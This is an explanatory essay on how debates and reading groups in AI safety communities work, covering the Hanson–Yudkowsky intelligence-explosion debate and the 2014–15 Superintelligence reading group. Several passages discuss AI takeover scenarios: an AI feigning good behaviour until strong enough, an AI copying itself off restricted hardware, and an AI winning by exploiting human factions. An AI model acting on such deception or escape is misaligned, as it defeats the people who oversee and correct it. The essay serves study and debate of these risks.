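# Structured debates and reading groups in AI safety communities: how they work and what they have shown

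## What it means to test an argument in a group

In a structured debate, people who disagree argue under rules they accepted beforehand, which may cover the topic, turns, moderation or judging. A reading group meets repeatedly to discuss set texts. The AI safety community is an overlapping network of researchers, forum writers, students and organisers who worry about severe risks from AI, and it has used both formats since about 2008. Its members write mostly on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They meet in university groups and at conferences, many of them in Berkeley, California, where the organisation behind LessWrong runs a campus for events.

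The community argues so much partly because it cares about claims that couldn't be tested by experiment when they were made. By 2008, some members were warning of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly become more capable by improving AI. Others expected that very capable systems would resist attempts to switch them off. No such systems existed, so people could only check each other's reasoning.

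People in the community disagree widely about P(doom), their shorthand for a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, at below 1 percent. Field surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI and found that their opinions clustered. Those who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could always turn it off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Those who expected drives for self-preservation to emerge tended to think that researchers should worry. The exact percentages are unreliable, because only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers among them came through a single fellowship.

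Field connects the split to two approaches, engineering and philosophical. People who take the engineering approach start from existing systems and the faults they already show, while those who take the philosophical approach think about the limit of very advanced systems and will entertain thought experiments that look implausible for current ones. Debates between them are frustrating because a thought experiment about a superhuman machine does little to persuade someone who wants to see the fault in a running system.

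### Five aims

An organiser may want a debate or reading group to expose an error, find the claim that would resolve a disagreement if settled, change a participant's mind, shift an audience's views, or teach newcomers. A format can do well on one of these goals and fail on the others.

The clearest evidence that groups expose errors comes from a logic puzzle, the Wason card selection task. Four cards show, say, E, K, 4 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is the E and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. A common mistake is to turn the 4 instead of the 7, but nothing behind the 4 could break the rule. In *DeliData* (2021), Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos had people solve the puzzle alone, discuss it in small groups by text chat, and answer again. Depending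 on the sample, 11 to 19 percent were exactly right alone and 32 to 57 percent after the discussion. *Due deference to denialism*, a philosophical paper on why people reject established science, cites a larger increase, from around 10 percent to 70 percent.

*The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024), which uses the same 500 groups, found that 64 percent of them did better after discussion, so about a third did no better or got worse. Average agreement within the groups was between 0.83 and 0.92, well above the share of correct answers, so many groups must have agreed on a wrong answer.

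Even the good result depends on the puzzle having an answer that people can prove to each other. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* summarises earlier work showing that a single member can correct a mistaken majority when the group shares enough concepts to demonstrate conclusively that an answer is right or wrong. The strength of the argument persuades the majority, however confident the speaker is. Anyone can see the point about the 7 once somebody makes it, but few questions about AI risk can be settled this way. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) bases its main claims on the card puzzle and treats a classroom discussion of the ethics of AI-assisted hiring as exploratory only, because there is no correct answer against which to score a consensus. A debate on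 AI risk usually cannot show the group that a conclusion is false, though it can still catch a misquoted figure or an inference that does not follow.

Often the more realistic goal is to find out where two people disagree. A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. If someone fears AI only because they expect it to acquire its own goals, that expectation is their crux, and discussing computer chips will not change their mind. A double crux is a claim that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both of them.

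Two exercises are meant to help people do this. LessWrong defines steelmanning as constructing the strongest possible version of a view, the opposite of attacking a straw man. The debater then argues against that version. To pass an ideological Turing test, a person must state an opponent's actual position so well that its holders cannot tell the speaker is an outsider. A steelman, by contrast, may be an argument the opponent never held, and refuting it then does not address the real disagreement. People can also be too charitable. *Strawmen, steelmen, and mithrilmen* describes a habit, which its author often sees among effective altruists, of treating an argument as much stronger than it is and accepting it without understanding the reasons.

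A group can identify where its members disagree without resolving the disagreement. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports on a tournament in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent on average, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of general prediction, put it at 0.38 percent. Both groups thought powerful AI was about 90 percent likely by then, so different views on whether the technology would arrive can't explain the gap. The two groups still showed little convergence after extensive discussion.

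In AI safety communities, an update is a change in how probable someone thinks a claim is. The best experiment on whether debating produces updates is *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), which followed 473 debaters at four international student tournaments where organisers assign sides at random. The researchers paid debaters for accurate answers about facts related to the motion. Before debaters learned their sides, the two sides' beliefs matched. After fifteen minutes of preparation, they differed by about 7 percentage points, with each side leaning towards the facts that suited its case. An hour of debate narrowed the gap only to about 5 points. Debaters also became more confident that teams arguing their side in other rooms would win, and the gap on that measure grew from about 6 points before the debate to 8 after it.

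The debaters could still count more arguments for the other side after the debate than before it, so people can learn an opponent's case without changing their own belief. Differences that followed the debaters' own political leanings shrank, while the gap between the assigned sides persisted, which suggests that the assigned role kept reinforcing it. These debaters were students arguing sides they had not chosen, and a researcher defending a published position may well have more reason to hold on to it.

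Audience members can change their minds when neither debater does, and for reasons that have little to do with who is right. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results*, a commentary on a debate he had won, suspects that people vote for points they have rarely heard, understand at once and like the sound of. Some changes in opinion also don't show up in the vote count. Robert Rosenkranz, founder of the American series Open to Debate, often talks to audience members who voted the same way twice but were surprised to find the other side's arguments respectable.

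Reading groups mostly aim at newcomers, as do cohort courses, multi-week programmes in which small fixed groups discuss a shared curriculum, usually with a facilitator who runs the discussion without arguing a side. Newcomers can learn to repeat the standard arguments without testing them. There is plenty to teach. In Field's survey, 63 percent of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal. People who knew the term were somewhat less inclined to call the risks overstated, and Field infers that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the cause could just as easily run the other way, since people who already worry about AI read more about it. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary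 news story about AI. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. However, with 87 people split among four texts, only a large effect would have been detectable, and a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for weeks of discussion.

### Reading an audience vote

In an Oxford-style debate, two sides argue for and against a motion, and the audience votes before and after the debate. The change between the two votes is called the audience shift. *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016) describes the usual scoring rule, in which listeners vote for, against or undecided, and the side whose share grows by more percentage points wins. In a debate on the motion that millennials don't stand a chance, the For side gained 20 points and the Against side gained 5, so the For side won.

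Suppose 100 people vote, none of them undecided, and the motion goes from 60–40 to 57–43. The net shift is three votes. The gross shift, the number of people who changed sides, could be almost anything. If *a* people leave the For side and *b* people join it, the totals fix only that *a* − *b* = 3. Since *b* can lie anywhere between 0 and 40, somewhere between 3 and 83 people switched. Three of the possibilities:

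| Left the For side | Joined the For side | Total switches | Share of For voters lost | Share of Against voters lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 5% | 0% |
| 9 | 6 | 15 | 15% | 15% |
| 23 | 20 | 43 | 38% | 50% |

If three people switched sides, the debate had almost no effect. If 43 switched, it changed the minds of nearly half the audience, and the side that lost the vote converted a larger share of its opponents than the winning side did. If nine switched one way and six the other, the two sides were equally persuasive, and the more popular side lost ground only because it started with more supporters.

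Open to Debate's *Thoughts From The Lectern* describes a debate in which 8 percent of the audience switched from For to Against and another 8 percent switched the other way, so the undecided voters decided the result. *Winning a Debate* examines 88 debates from the same series, then called Intelligence Squared, which had recorded individual switches since 2012. In six of them, the official loser won over a larger share of its opponents and a larger share of the undecided than the winner did. In a debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous, the For side began with 57 percent, won over 44 percent of its opponents, lost 26 percent of its own supporters to them, and finished a point down.

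It is less clear how far the rule favours unpopular positions. For *Why Refuse To Debate*, the economist Robin Hanson compiled the results of 27 debates and found that the side with less support at the start almost always gained. Caplan points out that, in the extreme case, a position nobody holds beforehand cannot lose. *Winning a Debate* finds the pattern mainly when initial support is very high or very low. Against won six times out of seven when For started with at least 60 percent, but most motions start with between 20 and 50 percent support, and no strong bias is visible in that range. A separate analysis of 119 debates, published by Open to Debate, may explain part of the difference. It found that popular positions tended to lose support in debates on science and technology, and much less so in those on politics and economics. Science and technology, the category that includes motions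 about AI, also produced the largest swings, with a median of 15.3 points towards the winner, compared with 7.6 for politics.

All of this assumes that the same people vote twice. If seven For voters leave the 60–40 room early, the remaining 93 people vote 53 to 40, which gives the same 57–43 result as before even though nobody has changed their mind. *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* explains that the Soho Forum, a debate series Epstein directs, discards the ballots of people who vote only once, something that happens "not infrequently". Epstein also treats any margin below 5 points as a dead heat, partly because a supporter can vote insincerely the first time to look like a convert. Fourteen of the forum's 60 debates had ended that close. At the Munk Debate on AI in 2023, the voting system failed. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* recounts that the organisers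 asked for second votes by email and that nobody knows how many people answered.

### Four design choices

Debate formats in the community differ mainly in who judges, who controls the questions, whether the exchange is public, and whether anyone records a claim that could later prove wrong.

The judge may be an audience, a panel of experts, the participants themselves, or nobody. Debaters will try to please whoever is judging. In the student tournaments that Schwardmann and colleagues studied, expert adjudicators gave higher scores to debaters whose private beliefs happened to match their assigned side, although one would expect experts to be harder to charm than a crowd. Where judges reward conviction, showing doubt hurts a debater's chances. In *Better debates*, a LessWrong post presented as armchair speculation, tsvibt (2023) proposes dropping the vote and even the fixed sides, so that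 the debaters talk to each other instead of performing for a judge.

Whether a debate reaches a crux depends largely on who controls the questions. According to the same post, debaters talk past each other and spend their effort on claims that would change nobody's mind. The post proposes free conversation, with facilitators who ask whether a claim is a crux and point out when someone evades a question. A commenter with experience in a small political party objected that without time limits, the debater who is better at rhetoric or more willing to talk over people dominates. Another suggestion in the thread was to give each debater 20 minutes of complete control, as in a cross-examination. That would keep one debater from dominating the whole debate, but a debater who asked bad questions would waste the time.

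It is easier for people to concede a point in private, but outsiders learn nothing from a private debate and cannot check what happened. One proposal in the same discussion therefore aims only to inform outsiders, not to change the participants' minds. Two opponents would exchange statements of up to 10,000 words, revise them over several rounds in response to each other's drafts, and publish the final versions side by side. This is meant to remove weak arguments, because each author knows the other will expose them.

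Later events can show that a dated forecast was wrong, but they cannot do this for before-and-after votes, which record only what people believed on the night of the debate. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree on what evidence would bear on their dispute and report the result together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger recorded forecasts. This helps only if the forecasts can be scored soon enough, and the estimates of 3 percent and 0.38 percent for extinction by 2100 cannot be scored within most forecasters' lifetimes.

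## Hanson and Yudkowsky argue about an intelligence explosion, 2008–2011

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias. In June 2008 they traded posts about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind, and they argued about it again at much greater length in November and December. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that hoped to build a self-improving AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

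Hanson and Yudkowsky took turns publishing posts and answered each other in the comments, where any reader could join in. The debate had no judge, moderator or agreed motion. James Miller and Carl Shulman contributed guest posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange, along with many of their comments on each other's posts, in more than 700 pages.

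### The disagreement

On 18 November Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that somebody should be working out how to make it "friendly". They differed modestly on how it would be built. Hanson expected whole-brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer, while Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI by hand. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

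Yudkowsky called this going "foom", and he meant that it would happen within weeks or hours. His argument started from optimisation, the ability to find rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones. Evolution does this blindly and people do it by thinking, but in both cases the design process barely changes while its products improve. Better cats don't make evolution work better, and scientists build on earlier science with much the same brains as the first farmers. Yudkowsky allowed a few exceptions, such as sex and science, which improved the design process and sped up everything afterwards. He argued that an AI able to rewrite its own code could improve every part of its design process, and each improvement could make the next one easier to find.

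He illustrated the difference with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at a constant speed, the distance grows linearly, *x* = *ct*. If the speed is proportional to the distance already covered, so that d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, the distance grows exponentially. An AI below some threshold of ability would make no progress, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain, and an AI above it would improve faster and faster. But the world economy also builds on its own output and grows exponentially, so one AI could overtake the world only if it grew far faster than the economy and its gains stayed inside one system. Most of the debate was about those two conditions.

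Hanson argued from past accelerations in growth, of which he counted perhaps four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Going by their timing, another would be well overdue within a century, and the economy might then double every week to every month. So Hanson expected explosive growth too, but he doubted that one team would control it. He thought the first movers' advantage had shrunk because information leaked more easily. Humans displaced their rivals almost completely, but the first farmers did less well because many of their neighbours copied them. Northern Europe never took over the world through industry, partly because it needed trading partners.

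Hanson also imagined a company called UberTool that would secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it could emerge and dominate most industries. He said that Douglas Engelbart came closest to doing this. Engelbart proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 he showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. His team was years ahead, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and asked why a small team of AI minds should fare any better. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did too little to improve the minds that were designing them.

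Comments sometimes led to improvements in the posts. When Hanson listed factors that let one competitor dominate the rest, Yudkowsky objected that he was misusing the word "unfriendly", which Yudkowsky used to describe an AI's values, not its market share. Hanson apologised, reworded the sentence and added many of Yudkowsky's suggestions to the list.

### Historical patterns or mechanism

They had more trouble agreeing on what counts as a reason. An outside view is a prediction based on how similar cases turned out, and an inside view is one based on how the thing works. In *The Weak Inside View*, also on 18 November, Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view is better for familiar kinds of project, where planners tend to be too optimistic. For something truly new, he argued, people will only quarrel over which cases are similar, so it is better to think through the causes and draw rough conclusions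 where the support strongly favors one side. His example was Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power. Human engineers produced that trend, so if minds running a million times faster took over their work, progress ought to speed up, regardless of the past trend. He asked Hanson how surprised he would be if Hanson's own series of accelerations simply stopped.

Hanson replied that he put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. This was a large concession, because he was relying on the series, but Yudkowsky did not address it in either of his next two posts. Hanson wanted to see the analysis behind the claim that a sudden takeover was likely.

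The next day, in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson rejected the contrast between deep causes and surface resemblances. He wrote that all reasoning leaves out some details, and that which ones matter depends on the purpose. A hammer's length and the mass of its head matter for how hard it hits, while its texture and colour matter for how it would look on a wall. Likewise, he argued, the concepts economists use to study innovation might suit the creation of machine minds, and by those concepts humans, farming and industry were relevantly alike. Yudkowsky commented that nobody could have predicted the origin of life from earlier events, though one could in principle have modelled it from the behaviour of atoms. Hanson asked whether he had "completely failed to communicate", since he had just listed many ways to reason that were neither analogy nor causal modelling.

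Yudkowsky made the best objection of the exchange in his reply of 20 November, *Whence Your Abstractions?* He pointed out that Hanson's examples all involved examining the hammer directly. None involved predicting how a hammer would behave by grouping it with other objects, the way Hanson grouped self-improving AI with farming. Yudkowsky also argued that choosing which features to consider already depends on imagining causes. Hanson had said that volume and mass determine how hard a tool is to carry, but a thin ten-foot pin has little of either and is still awkward to carry. People notice that shape matters once they picture the pin in the toolkit.

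Hanson then gave a causal reason for his grouping. He commented that Yudkowsky's scenario was about the growth of a mostly autonomous system whose capacity depends mainly on its knowledge, and that thousands of researchers had spent decades testing concepts for such systems. The two men could now have debated a specific question, which was what assumptions of growth economics fail when the researcher is also the thing being improved. But Yudkowsky's next posts returned to the history of life.

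### A theory without a test

Another exchange began in June and resumed five months later. When Yudkowsky first set out his theory of optimisation, Hanson worked out what it predicted. If changes to the design process speed up growth, the largest jumps should have come with natural selection and human culture, smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science, and much smaller ones with everything else. Hanson didn't find this pattern. Perhaps two of the five dramatic events in the early fossil record fitted the second group, and none fitted the first. Humans, farming and industry had raised growth rates by similar amounts. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming.

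Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was overinterpreting him and that he had not thought of farming. Hanson made a reply that was hard to rebut, asking why anyone should expect the next such change to cause a speed-up if such changes had not caused the past ones.

In *Observing Optimization*, on 21 November, Yudkowsky argued that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing. Yudkowsky's theory was about how fast good designs accumulate, and populations and harvests are a poor guide to that. Suppose a new kind of wolf uses 10 percent more energy and hunts 20 percent better. With a fixed supply of rabbits, it will replace the old kind, and the wolf population will shrink even though evolution has progressed. This is a fair point, and biologists had already struggled to define progress in evolution. But Hanson pointed out that it also left Yudkowsky's theory with no supporting data.

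Yudkowsky said that he needed a close fit to data only for precise forecasts, and that he was asking easier questions, such as whether the curves would fall in the narrow range that allows a smooth, gradual takeoff. But much of his disagreement with Hanson was about whether that range is narrow. Someone who thinks that improvements come in small pieces, each harder to find than the last, will think the range is wide.

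At this point the two began to disagree about how to conduct the debate. Hanson saw no point in continuing until Yudkowsky made his main argument directly. He explained that at talks he waits for the speaker's main point and challenges only what bears on it. Yudkowsky preferred to go through the premises in order and settle each disagreement as it came up, because he worried that starting from the conclusion would push both of them into rationalising. Either method could have worked if both had used it. Yudkowsky suggested that a debate meant to end in agreement might need a different set-up from the usual internet argument.

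At one point Hanson tried to state Yudkowsky's argument, much as in an ideological Turing test. In Hanson's version, a machine can change more of itself than a brain can, so it will grow faster, and whatever grows faster eventually wins. Yudkowsky didn't accept this summary and offered a different one in a comment, apologising for writing in a rush. He also complained that Hanson wrongly expected to know what he would say next.

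### The debate at Jane Street

On 29 June 2011 the two debated in front of an audience at Jane Street, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. Each had about five minutes to open, and for the rest of the 90 minutes they questioned each other and took questions from the audience.

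The live format brought them much sooner to a crux, which was whether a mind owes its power to its architecture (a few deep principles of design) or to its content (the mass of things it knows). Hanson compared minds to cities. New York has plenty of design flaws, but few New Yorkers would move to a better-planned city built in the desert. Yudkowsky compared humans with chimpanzees, whose brains have nearly the same parts. Chimpanzees know things that people don't, such as how to fish for ants with a branch, but no amount of such knowledge makes them scientists. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights to build a mind, and thought that one or two insights as large as the one that set humans apart would let an AI outrun everyone else. Hanson thought this scenario resembled a Bond villain inventing everything on a private island.

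Hanson conceded that one team might gain a sudden lead through brain emulation. An emulation doesn't work at all until it is right, and then it works as well as a person. If computing power were already cheap when a team succeeded, that team could run a great many copies. Hanson thought it relatively unlikely that computing would be cheap by then.

In a few minutes, an audience member did what a good facilitator would do and got Hanson and Yudkowsky to agree on a conditional. He asked whether a faster climb from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability would make it more likely that one group pulled ahead. Hanson asked whether he meant one machine or all of them, then agreed, provided every other speed stayed the same. The questioner then connected this to the number of insights, since many small ones take longer to accumulate and leak in the meantime.

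Speaking quickly in front of a crowd can also lead to mistakes. Yudkowsky said that a mind running a million times faster than a human one would live through a year in 31 seconds and through all the time since Socrates in about eight hours. The first figure is right, but at that rate 2,400 years would take about 21 hours. Nobody corrects him in the transcript that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, though the mistake doesn't affect his argument.

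### Twenty missing votes

The audience voted on paper before and after the debate. Hanson (2011) reports in *Debating Yudkowsky* that Yudkowsky led 45–40 before and Hanson led 33–32 after, which matches the moderator's announcement in the transcript. So 85 people took a side at the start and 65 at the end.

A reader in a LessWrong thread, *Hanson debating Yudkowsky Jun 2011*, noticed that the 20 missing votes far outnumber the change in the margin, which was only six. Suppose that everyone in the second count had also taken a side in the first, and that *m* of the missing voters had started with Yudkowsky. He would then have kept 45 − *m* supporters. Since he ended with 32, a net 13 − *m* people must have switched to Hanson. The count doesn't reveal *m*, which could be anything from 0 to 20:

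| Missing voters who began with Yudkowsky | Missing voters who began with Hanson | Net switches between the sides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 13 to Hanson |
| 13 | 7 | none |
| 20 | 0 | 7 to Yudkowsky |

Hanson may have converted more than a quarter of Yudkowsky's supporters, or Yudkowsky may have converted some of Hanson's and still lost. The moderator, who called the tally "highly unscientific", said that many more people were now undecided, and Hanson replied that they should be. If all the missing votes came from people who became undecided, and nobody changed sides, Yudkowsky lost 29 percent of his supporters and Hanson lost 18 percent.

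Hanson put his "win" in quotation marks and said that contrarians usually win such debates. In an earlier debate with Bryan Caplan, he had narrowed the vote against him from 42–10 to 25–20. The LessWrong reader thought missing votes spoiled that result too, but only seven were missing. On the same assumption, a net 10 to 17 people must have switched to Hanson's side.

### What later AI systems showed

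*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong post from 2023, picks out claims in the book that later events can test. For each claim, it compares how surprised each writer's readers would have been by what happened, and it finds Hanson slightly ahead overall.

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, a project that tried to build intelligence by entering facts into a database by hand. Hanson admired Cyc and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky thought it understood almost nothing, and modern language models do not need it. Yudkowsky was also right that AI would come before brain emulation, though both men were very unsure about the dates.

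Hanson was closer to right about whether progress would spread between AI projects. Yudkowsky expected projects to remain so different that they could hardly share improvements. He thought even two AIs with the same design would form concepts in effectively different languages. Hanson predicted that designs would converge, as they do in most technologies. Most of the field has since settled on neural networks, and largely on one kind, the transformer, so a better transformer helps with speech, images and text. Developers can even merge two related image models by averaging their internal numbers. Hanson was also closer to right about computing power. Yudkowsky had estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's, but progress in the following years depended on enormous increases in computing power.

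The evidence on architecture and content is mixed. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying human games, and Yudkowsky took this to refute the idea that AI progress depends on accumulated human knowledge. Hanson considered it very weak evidence, since he had always allowed that narrow tools could progress quickly without such knowledge. The far more general language models learned from a large share of everything people have written, which favours Hanson. Yet their designs are simple and they handle many subjects, and Yudkowsky has said that reality turned out to be even further from Hanson's view than he had argued. He remembers telling Hanson that humans can design cars without a part of the brain for car design, but the post's author searched the book and couldn't find that argument. Yudkowsky has also admitted he was surprised that AI became far more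 capable through added computing power, without the self-improvement he had thought rapid gains would require.

A newer result partly supports each side. Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, interviews an OpenAI researcher about the system that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The system used 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, and Patel estimates that a person working full time would need about 4,000 years to do as much thinking. That is close to the compression of time Yudkowsky described at Jane Street, and it happened inside one company, with an unreleased model. But running thousands of agents took a vast amount of computing, which is very different from the "brain in a box in a basement" that he and Hanson had argued about.

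No AI has yet overtaken the rest of the world. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that in early 2026 many experts suddenly began to predict that an intelligence explosion was imminent. If it never happens, that will be only weak evidence about who was right in 2008. Someone who gives an event a 10 percent chance also expects it not to happen, and its absence favours a 1 percent forecast over a 10 percent one by a likelihood ratio of only 99 to 90.

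### What the debate was good for

The debate failed by the standard the two men set themselves. A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann implies, roughly, that rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot keep disagreeing once each knows what the other thinks. Both men knew the theorem, and at Jane Street Yudkowsky called their continued disagreement "really quite embarrassing". Three years later Hanson was still writing posts arguing against a local explosion.

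Some LessWrong users were frustrated that so many pages had changed neither man's mind, and blamed the lack of a method for separating strong arguments from distractions. Others replied that the readers had benefited, because Hanson and Yudkowsky had to spell out intuitions they might otherwise have left unstated, and because readers learned distinctions they could apply themselves, between local and global growth, architecture and content, and the inside and outside views. This second view seems right, and it helps explain why people could still score the argument 15 years later and why Jane Street scheduled a new panel on the question for October 2026. But nobody measured what readers learned, and the people who praise the debate are mostly those who stayed in the community.

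One listener in the 2011 thread found Hanson much more effective, and wondered whether this was because he usually summarised Yudkowsky's last point fairly before answering it, while Yudkowsky replied without doing so. The listener admitted to having leaned Hanson's way from the start.

A writer at Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. The writer preferred to learn about the world by observation rather than imagination. Hanson and Yudkowsky had spent little time on this doubt because both thought machine intelligence was coming. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, LessWrong's overview of the dispute, Dai and Crowley recommend the book to most readers new to the debate. The book includes a summary by Kaj Sotala that is more than 50 pages long.

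## Reading groups form around shared texts, 2011–2020

Between 2006 and 2009, Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of posts about reasoning, science and AI, which the LessWrong community calls the Sequences. By 2011, regular users took many of the ideas in them for granted, but newcomers struggled to get through so many old posts, and it was hard to start a conversation underneath one. In April 2011, the users Alexandros and Unnamed proposed in *New Less Wrong Feature* that volunteers rerun the Sequences at one post a day, so that many people would read the same post at the same time. They counted 702 posts, enough for almost two years. *Introduction to the Sequence Reruns* (Unnamed, 2011) gave the volunteers a template for each day's post, with a link to the original, a short summary and a new comment section.

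Few people used the comment sections. Before the reruns were a quarter done, a user called Grognor asked the volunteers to stop, because almost nobody took part and the new threads split the discussion of each post in two. A volunteer, MinibearRex, replied that several people, including readers who never commented, had privately said they appreciated the reruns. MinibearRex also thought there was little left to say, because the community now accepted what had started out as one man's strange opinions on Hanson's blog, and anyone with something new to add would write a new post.

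If that is right, readers learned a vocabulary from the reruns but did little to test the ideas behind it. People who found the ideas wrong may have gone elsewhere. Some readers wanted the reruns to include the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson, and one said it would be strange to rerun Yudkowsky's half and leave out Hanson's. In an informal poll, the comment in favour of including the debate got 11 points and the comment against it got none.

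### *Superintelligence*, half a chapter at a time

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argues that machines far more intelligent than people could take control of the world, and that it would be hard to give them goals people would endorse. A speaker in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) describes starting a reading group on a near-complete draft of the book, so that people able to work on technical problems would think about strategy too.

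After *Superintelligence* was published, the researcher Katja Grace ran a reading group on LessWrong for MIRI that was open to everyone. It lasted 29 weeks, from 15 September 2014 to 30 March 2015. In her announcement, *Superintelligence reading group*, she welcomed newcomers, experts and people with no time to read the book. She posted every Monday at 6pm Pacific time so that people who wanted a quick exchange could be online together, while others could reply whenever they liked.

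Each post covered about half a chapter. Grace summarised the argument claim by claim, with page numbers, then added notes, ideas for further research and the reading for the following week. She posted her questions in the comments, where each could have its own thread. In some weeks she also quoted a critic of the book in a section called "Another view".

Many of the notes explained terms. In the first post, *Superintelligence Reading Group*, Grace warned that "human-level AI" might mean a machine that does a job as well as a person at any price, or one that does it as well for the same price. She added that a machine at least as good as people at every mental skill would be much better than them at many, so "human-level" would be an odd name for it. In week 20 a participant similarly split Bostrom's "value-loading problem" into three tasks: working out what people want, writing it down formally,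 and making it the AI's motivation. Another participant replied that only the last is value loading.

Commenters also caught mistakes. Under Grace's first post, a reader objected that Bostrom's case depends much less on economic growth than her summary implied, and Grace agreed that the growth arguments weren't central. A user called gallabytes praised the book's opening fable, in which sparrows set out to raise an owl before they know how to tame one, as a way to convey the idea of AI risk to someone who had never read about it. After trying the fable on some acquaintances, gallabytes added to the comment that most of them, even knowing the book's title, thought it was about the futility of bending nature to human whims.

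Readers also raised basic objections in the first thread. NxGenSentience asked why engineers couldn't stop at human-level AI by building its mind into fixed chips, with no wireless connection and a power cell that people had to replace. leplen answered that such an AI could copy itself as software onto ordinary computers, and that anyone who understood how to build a human-level mind would probably know how to improve it. John_Maxwell proposed a contest to find the weakest argument in each chapter and posted a first entry, written in a simple cipher.

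### How participation fell

The comment counts on LessWrong's *Reading Group* page total 1,753 for the 29 weeks, with 42 percent of the comments in the first five.

| Weeks | Main subjects | Comments | Average per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | History, forecasts, routes to superintelligence | 734 | 147 |
| 6–10 | Speed of the takeoff, power, goals | 337 | 67 |
| 11–15 | How AI could turn on people, methods of control | 207 | 41 |
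| 16–20 | Tool AIs, worlds with many AIs, loading values | 184 | 37 |
| 21–25 | Learning values and choosing them | 201 | 40 |
| 26–29 | Strategy and collaboration | 90 | 23 |

The first week drew 233 comments. Week 22, on designing institutions for AIs, drew 11, and week 23, on coherent extrapolated volition, drew 98. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and many LessWrong users probably had an opinion on it before reading the book.

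The decline mattered because Bostrom's argument builds slowly. Weeks 9 to 12 covered the core of his case for danger: that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, that most goals give an AI reason to seek power, that an AI might behave well only until it is strong enough not to, and that the result could be catastrophic. These four weeks drew 214 comments in total, fewer than the first week alone, when the reading was mostly about economic history and board games. But comments are a poor measure of readership, and some of the later discussions were very good.

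### The Spanish conquest as a test case

In week 7, *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) covered the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for complete world domination. JoshuaFox suggested the Spanish conquests as a historical example, arguing that a few hundred men under Cortés conquered the Aztecs and a similar force under Pizarro conquered the Incas, so the first victory was no fluke. SteveG objected that the Spaniards had won by taking leaders hostage and by accidentally bringing diseases to which they themselves were immune. An anonymous user added that the Spaniards had fought with far more than a few hundred men, because local rebels joined them, wrongly expecting to benefit afterwards.

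Nobody answered the objection about allies for about five years. Then Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, replied that an AI would have local help too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow in charge at the end. His comment has the highest score in the thread. It answers the objection but changes the claim. JoshuaFox had argued that a small group with superior technology can beat a large one, while Kokotajlo described a newcomer that wins by exploiting other people's quarrels and needs much less technology.

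Nobody properly answered the objection about disease. JoshuaFox set it aside because the Spaniards hadn't spread disease on purpose, but that weakens the example, since an accident isn't evidence of what superior ability can do. Another user suggested that computer networks similarly lack immunity to attacks tailored by an AI, but this doesn't show that the Spaniards would have won without smallpox. No one in the exchange tried to estimate how much disease contributed to the conquest.

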